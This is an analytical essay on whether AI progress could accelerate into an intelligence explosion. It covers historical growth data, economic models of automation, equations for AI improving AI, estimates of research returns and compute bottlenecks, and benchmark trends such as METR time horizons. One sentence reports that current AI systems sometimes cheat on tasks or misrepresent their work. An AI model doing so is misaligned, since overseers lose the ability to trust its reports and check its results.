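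In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, one reply objects that he tested too strict a version of the idea. He set out to reject the claim that growth rates rise in proportion to the size of the economy (r = 2, as in Kremer's model). Any value of r above 1 still gives a singularity, and the reply estimates r at about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. The objection is correct, but it only helps if a smooth curve is the right description. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's best guess is that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously.

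Some economists still look for deep regularities in this record. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) applies the hard-steps model from the debate over evolution to date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, and describes what followed as a growth spiral. But the date depends on assuming exactly six hard steps, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Kurzweil's milestones

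The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea of acceleration beyond economics. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he combined fifteen lists of important events, from the origin of life to the computer, and plotted the time between each event and the one before it. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrank towards the present. He predicted that machine intelligence would transform human life by 2045, a change he calls "the Singularity", though he doesn't mean that anything becomes infinite.

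Theodore Modis, the S-curve forecaster, had published a similar analysis of thirteen lists in 2002. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to them and preferred the logistic, which implied that the pace of change was already at its peak. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticised Kurzweil for extending such trends without a ceiling and for relying on milestones whose importance is a matter of judgement.

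The choice of events matters because people remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian always picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap after each event is nine tenths of its age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who chose events this way in 1800 would have drawn the same line, with the events crowding towards 1800.

Kurzweil tried to avoid this problem by using lists that other people had made, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. That protects him from the charge of choosing events to suit his theory, but the people who made those lists were all looking back from the present day. The price of computing is better evidence, because using it doesn't require anyone to judge which events are important. It fell throughout the twentieth century as engineers moved from mechanical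 calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Kurzweil accepts that each of these technologies followed an S-curve, and he expects new ones to keep replacing the old.

Economic growth has not accelerated as the price of computing has fallen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no increase in trend growth, and annual growth in the United States has passed 3.5 per cent this century only in a couple of unusual years, such as 2021, when the economy rebounded from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book and argues that output statistics miss much of the benefit of digital products, which are often free. That is partly true, but it can't show that growth accelerated.

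### Explosive growth from automation

Garfinkel's and Modis's objections are about history. If they are right, nobody can predict the date of an explosion by extrapolating a curve, but AI could still restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. Economists have raised other objections about AI itself, which would hold even if every ancient figure were exact.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed both kinds in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. At that rate, about 30 per cent a year, output would double every 2.6 years.

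Their main argument is that machines able to replace workers would remove the limit that the number of workers now sets on growth. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less output unless there are extra people to work with them. Suppose instead that machines can do every job, including building more machines, and that a set of them costs three times what it produces in a year. If the owners reinvest half of the output, the stock of machines grows by about 17 per cent a year without any new ideas. If research then halves the cost of the machines, growth rises to 33 per cent.

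Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments to explosive growth and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. They were least sure about regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, how fast automation would happen and how much superhuman abilities would be worth. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

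Bottlenecks have since become central to the debate among economists. Suppose a product requires ten tasks that take equal time, and AI makes nine of them instant. Workers can then produce ten times as much, but output stops rising until AI can do the tenth task too. Output grows by 26 per cent a year if automating the nine tasks takes ten years, but by less than 5 per cent a year if it takes fifty. A bottleneck therefore limits how far output can rise, but the speed of automation determines whether growth is explosive before output reaches that limit.

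In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build these "weak links" into a model based on the history of American automation. Growth in the model accelerates so slowly that output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of tasks that AI is likely to take over within ten years by the savings on each, and finds that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over the decade.

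In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo instead assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, the economy then automates every task that would hold growth back, people keep some of the work that growth doesn't depend on, and output grows in step with computing power. His model doesn't predict how soon that happens, or how fast computing power can grow once it needs ever more land, energy and chip factories.

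These results conflict less than they seem to, because the economists make different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's estimate covers tasks that AI of roughly the current kind could take over in a decade, and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Jones and Tonetti include research but expect automation to advance at about its historical pace. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Restrepo, ask what happens once machines can do nearly everything. Whether to expect growth near the low estimates or near 30 per cent therefore depends more on whether AI will soon handle the last and hardest tasks than on how well a hyperbola fits the past.

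## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Economists study how AI would affect the whole economy, but others have modelled AI research alone to see how progress would change once AI did most of the research. A nuclear chain reaction also feeds on itself, but it is a simpler process than AI improving AI.

### Reproduction and generation time

When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before it, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,150 generations. A generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second, so the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes, and the operators had plenty of time to shut it down. Generations lasted that long only because some neutrons, less than 1 per cent, emerge seconds after the fission that produces them. If those neutrons had emerged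 immediately, the power would have doubled in little more than a second. In an atomic bomb, each generation is about twice as large as the last and takes about a hundred-millionth of a second.

The growth of a chain reaction depends on its reproduction factor (the size of each generation relative to the last) and its generation time. While both stay constant, growth is exponential. AI research could grow faster than exponentially, because a better AI might raise the reproduction factor or shorten the generation time. It could also slow down, because new ideas get harder to find.

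*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI that improves AI using a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. If the number is below 1, the effect of an improvement weakens with each development cycle, and if it is above 1, the effect grows. AI doesn't have to reach a particular level of capability to cross this threshold. A mediocre system might cross it in a well-organised laboratory, while a much better one might not if the remaining problems were hard enough.

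Feedback below the threshold can still greatly increase total improvement. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to add another improvement 0.8 times as large in the next cycle. The total is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., which adds up to five times the original improvement.

### The standard model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

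**dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)**

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects that twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, since they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number speeds up progress by 62 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent unless the number of researchers rises.

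With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. The result can change when AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

**dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)**

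If C stays fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra labour from each improvement then outweighs the extra difficulty. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent. This is the same feedback loop as in Kremer's population model, except that the extra labour comes from copies of software instead of population growth.

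Ord points out that efficiency gains in the model lead to an explosion in the amount of labour, with each worker only as intelligent as before. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

That bound holds only if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, more researchers can make up for any lack of ability. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do more of the tasks. If an essential task requires Radford's level of insight,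 even a million weaker researchers may be unable to do it.

### Estimates of the returns

Many researchers report the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β, and confusingly also call it r. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but their values differ. For example, a ratio of 1.9 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5 if λ is 1, and about 1.3 if λ is 0.6.

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate from history. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI.

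The result depends heavily on the data used. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. If total research effort tripled each year, the lower estimate gives a ratio of about 0.8, so progress would fade under full automation, and the higher one gives 2.1, so it would accelerate.

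In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly compared doublings of software efficiency with doublings of cumulative research effort. They concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a later simulation, Davidson and Tom Houlden let the ratio vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so they too allowed for both outcomes.

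Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio from historical data ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial.

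An exponent just above 1 would have much less dramatic consequences. The table assumes that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all research, and that computing power then stays fixed.

| Exponent r | Improvement needed before growth is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1.2 | 100,000-fold | 4.1 years |
| 1.1 | 10-billion-fold | 8.2 years |

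At r = 1.1, growth accelerates, but software would probably reach a ceiling long before it had improved ten-billion-fold. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less than how far above 1 it is and how much further software can improve.

The estimates above cover software alone. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) derive a condition for several technologies that improve each other. They put the strength of each link into a matrix, and growth accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research on that technology by 0.7 per cent and research on the other by 0.4 per cent. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but if both improve by 1 per cent, research on each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough for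 growth to accelerate.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that if competing developers share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even when no single developer's research could. Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. These loops could make AI progress self-amplifying when software improvements alone would not, but they are slower because companies have to buy equipment and build data centres.

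### The dispute over computing power

AI systems that do research need computers both to think and to run experiments. Whether they could keep speeding up with a fixed supply of computers depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The next table shows what happens if research labour rises a million-fold while computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weight.

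| σ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 250,000-fold |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour alone can raise research effort without limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, based on how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed with the relative prices of the two. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, σ was close to zero, so an explosion would need more computing power however many AI researchers there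 were.

The same history supports both answers because companies acquired much more computing power while also training much larger models. A laboratory can now run far more small experiments than it could a few years ago, but it may be able to run only slightly more near full size, so the answer depends on whether small experiments are still as informative as they were. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research computing power and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

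Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might improve these predictions, but some ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. The rest went into experiments and other work. OpenAI evidently found experiments valuable at that scale, but this doesn't show how far better thinking could replace them.

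Other bottlenecks could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training system has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power that part needs to zero, the whole system would only become twice as efficient. Parts already close to their limit also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for instance, AI could at most double its speed.

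*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first, but people still have to climb for the rest. Later gains from automated research may therefore be smaller than the early ones, unless agents also learn to find the harder improvements.

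### Why generation time decides whether growth can be infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that the infinite growth in these models depends on this assumption.

Even continuous growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), which might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. The exponent of the growth curve then grows exponentially, but A is finite at every date. This is a narrow case among continuous models, and it is easy to miss because the standard equation goes from exponential growth at r = 1 to a singularity at any higher value.

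If AI improves in discrete steps, its capability normally stays finite at any finite date. Suppose that each pass around the improvement loop adds A² to capability A. In continuous time, this rule gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In steps, starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. These numbers grow very quickly, but A is finite after any finite number of passes, so it could become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many passes came before it. That can't happen if each pass takes at least a month.

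Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if the generation times of all passes add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, so they never produce a singularity, however large the improvements are. If the times do add up to a finite total, even adding the same fixed amount to A in each pass produces a singularity.

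In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case that meets both conditions. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI takes over the work of producing each doubling. After the first doubling, the AI runs twice as fast, so it finishes the second in one year. Later doublings take half a year, a quarter of a year and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

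Now suppose that building and installing faster computers takes at least three months. The doubling time shrinks to three months and then stays there. With four doublings a year, computers become 2⁴ = 16 times as fast every year, so growth is exponential again. The table shows how long each case takes.

| Increase in speed | Always 2 years per doubling | Halving times, no minimum | Halving times, 3-month minimum |
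|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 8 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 4 years | 5.25 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | 4 years | 7.75 years |

The minimum removes the singularity, but a million-fold increase takes less than eight years instead of forty. Growth in this example speeds up and then settles into a faster exponential, as Ord expects. If computers could only become 1,000 times as fast, growth would flatten during the sixth year and form an S-curve.

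Real loops have very different generation times. Ord estimates that replacing the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's chips would take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly. Chan and colleagues report that a leading model's training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

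A falling doubling time doesn't imply a falling generation time. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. The doubling time is shrinking, so growth is super-exponential, but each generation may take as long as before and achieve more. If the pattern continued, capability would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reasoning training.

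Change could be worryingly fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI gains intelligence ever faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because growth has to stay extremely fast over a very large increase in intelligence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

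One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, since the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find. Even a small increase in difficulty becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles.

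The standard model includes this increase, as β, but it also lets the number of AI researchers compound. The outcome depends on which grows faster, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that the number of researchers could. He cites an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling also doubled research labour, labour would grow much faster than difficulty.

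Chips are an unusually favourable case, and better chips don't design their successors unaided. The calculation also leaves out the years it takes to build a factory. But it shows that the existence of diminishing returns is not enough to rule out an explosion. Critics have to show that diminishing returns are stronger than the feedback, and in the estimates for AI software, which is stronger depends on the data.

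Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. As in the economists' models of automation, speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times as fast. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which AI can't make thousands of times faster overnight. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but Ord uses a tenfold speed-up to show that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion.

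Thorstad adds that resources and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for transistors, which are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. The dispute is over how far away those limits are.

His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Like the chess record, these results depend partly on the scale used to measure performance, and they can't show whether each better system helps produce the next one sooner.

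Thorstad also examines arguments for an explosion, including one by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers reasoned that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His evidence was that Alan Turing, though not vastly more able than an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It provides little evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement.

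Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Thorstad by name, though Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Chan and colleagues respond to similar objections but defend a more modest claim. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, which could happen even if growth slowed long before AI became as far above humans as humans are above mice. Thorstad's arguments are strong against the claim that AI will get that far above humans, but much weaker against the claim Chan and colleagues defend.

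### How much AI research AI does today

AI has already begun to help improve AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

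The laboratories' own figures measure different things:

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median daily spending on AI per researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August 2026 |

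Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so the first figure overstates AI's contribution to progress. If coding took up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and became instantaneous, that researcher could get only about 1.7 times as much done. The 26 per cent figure is closer to the input the mathematical models require, but Anthropic used its own AI models to rate the work. The figure also doesn't measure how valuable the work was.

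The OpenAI figure comes from a chart on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Spending rose steeply from late July, and Willison guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Higher spending suggests that researchers found the tools useful, but the new model may also have cost more to run.

Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

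Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the whole loop can sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency responds to research effort, how much research effort responds to better AI, and how much AI capability responds to greater efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

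Chan and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the loop to reach the threshold. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a model ten points better than the last makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold rate. They also find that the increase per point has been rising, and they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

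The current figure is about 60 per cent of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires, measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits compounding gains. In the simplest version of the model, if the figure stayed there, the feedback would eventually make efficiency grow about two and a half times as fast as it would from growth in staff and computing power alone. Current feedback may therefore explain a good part of recent progress without causing an explosion.

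The 9 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but self-reports are still a weak basis for deciding which side of a threshold the industry is on.

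The loop could also become self-sustaining in AI research but not elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. Better algorithms might do less to improve broad capabilities, which AI can't practise as easily inside a laboratory.

### Returns outside the measured range

Better measurements of r would not settle whether progress will keep accelerating, because r may change. The standard equation assumes that returns are constant, so a single value of r determines all future growth. Suppose instead that r is 1.3 until software becomes a thousand times as efficient and 0.7 after that. Researchers who measured r during the first period would correctly find that progress was accelerating, but if they assumed that r would stay the same, they would predict a singularity that never came. Returns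 could also start below 1 and rise above it once AI took over the last tasks that depended on people.

Ord proves a general version of this point. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns over the entire range, so measuring only a finite part of it cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless the forecaster also assumes a particular formula. He still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one. When returns are close to 1, however, small measurement errors can reverse the forecast.

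Forecasters can learn more from how returns are changing and how much developers could shorten each cycle of AI improving AI. They need information that companies mostly keep private to estimate both. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

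## Which curve the measurements of AI fit

Outsiders can't see how fast the feedback loop runs inside an AI company, but they can test the AI systems the company produces. Analysts have fitted straight lines, exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas to several years of test results. They disagree partly because data are scarce and partly because they measure progress on different scales.

### One record on several scales

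Suppose an AI company tests its best system on the same exam every year, and the system's odds of answering a question correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) quadruple each year. The table shows these results as odds and in three other units. The Elo column treats the exam as a chess opponent, so 0 means the system is as likely to be right as wrong.

| Year | Odds | Elo points relative to the exam | Per cent correct | Questions per mistake |
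|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 64 | −722 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 to 16 | −482 | 5.9 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | −241 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 241 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 482 | 94 | 17 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 722 | 98.5 | 65 |

The same progress is exponential when measured in odds, linear in Elo points and an S-curve in per cent correct. In the last year, the percentage correct rises by less than 5 points, which looks like a plateau, but the number of questions per mistake almost quadruples. The long record of computer chess is likewise linear in Elo points and exponential in odds.

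A hyperbola is also possible. If a system's accuracy on an exam rises from 90 per cent by 2 percentage points a year, the number of questions it answers per mistake rises from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25 and then 50. In the fifth year the number becomes infinite, but only because the system now answers every question on that exam correctly. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that results from the choice of measure and disappears when another is used.

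Ord also shows that some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between odds and Elo points cannot create or remove a singularity. Acceleration does depend on the scale, so anyone who says that AI progress is accelerating has to name the scale, and preferably explain why that scale matters. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans might care most about the number of mistakes, which halves when accuracy rises from 98 to 99 per cent.

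### Why a fixed test ends in an S-curve

Designers usually build a new test from questions that current systems get wrong, so the first scores are close to zero. Because scores also have to flatten near 100 per cent, the results of a fixed test form an S-curve.

Scores can approach a test's maximum quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on a corrected version. Scores will now flatten because hardly any problems are left to solve, so the flattening is not evidence either way about whether AI is still getting better at mathematics.

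Scores also depend on test conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, in which its reasoning is deleted after every move, and 99.9 per cent when it could keep that reasoning. If the scores are treated as success rates, keeping the reasoning raised the odds of success almost 600-fold. A chart that mixed the two conditions would show a huge jump even though the AI had not changed.

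The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation with a statistical model similar to Elo ratings, in which a score depends on the difference between an AI's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

**odds of a correct answer = e^(a(C − D))**

The constant a describes how sharply a test separates weak systems from strong ones. If some systems have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so the index can keep rising after the old test saturates.

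Because C is in the exponent, the index is a logarithmic scale. A system whose odds of success quadruple every year gains the same number of points every year, so its ECI chart is a straight line. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Epoch AI chose a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150, so that score doesn't mean GPT-5 is twice as capable as a system that scores 75.

### How METR measures a time horizon

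METR publishes the best-known chart of AI progress, which measures capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, and each task's length is the average time of the successful attempts at it, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated themselves. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

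Kwa and colleagues fitted a formula to each system's successes and failures:

**odds of success = (h/t)^β**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds are 1 to 1, so the system succeeds half the time.

For example, a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizons of real systems were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for an hour, because systems that solve a task usually do it much faster than people (METR, 2026).

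The logarithm of the horizon plays the same role in METR's formula as capability does in Epoch AI's, so horizons should grow exponentially when the index grows linearly. The two organisations' figures roughly agree with this. The last horizon in the table is the least certain. It comes from METR's November 2026 update, which used longer tasks, but the source here is *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a press report on the update.

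| System | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About a work week |

From each row to the next, the index rises by about 3 to 5 points per doubling of the horizon. The two largely measure the same progress, though it looks steady on the index and explosive on the horizon.

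Small gains in reliability can produce this exponential growth. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord models an AI with a constant chance of failing at each step of a task. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5 per cent it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. Each time developers halve the error rate, the horizon doubles. If errors disappeared, the horizon would be infinite, but Ord points out that such a system would only be perfectly reliable at tasks like METR's. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it works.

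The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A straight line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's horizon together. o3's horizon was significantly above the line, which suggested that growth had already sped up.

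METR also checked whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days. On "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, systems did worse but improved at a similar rate. The horizon's length is much less certain than its growth rate. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it, so the same fix might count as a ten-minute task or a two-hour one, depending on who was timed.

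### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. When they tried a sigmoid, its inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, object that METR gave few details of the sigmoid fit. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

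Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each fit measures errors. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so mistaking 2 seconds for 4 counts as much as mistaking 2 hours for 4. The sigmoid minimises errors in minutes. An estimate of 5 minutes for GPT-2 would be 150 times too high but still count as a small error, so the last few systems largely determine the curve. Measured in minutes, their horizons had risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the fit put the inflection point in that period.

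The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased towards the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it to do well on this measure. They acknowledge both problems and say that they aren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible but think people should also take the possibility of a plateau seriously.

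They also propose a reason for a plateau. In their second model, the horizon is the product of a base capability and a boost from reasoning training, each of which follows its own sigmoid. A new factor can keep growth going after an old one flattens, as in a chain of successive technologies. The fit put the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the horizon would then level off, and from July 2026 the forecast falls increasingly below METR's exponential.

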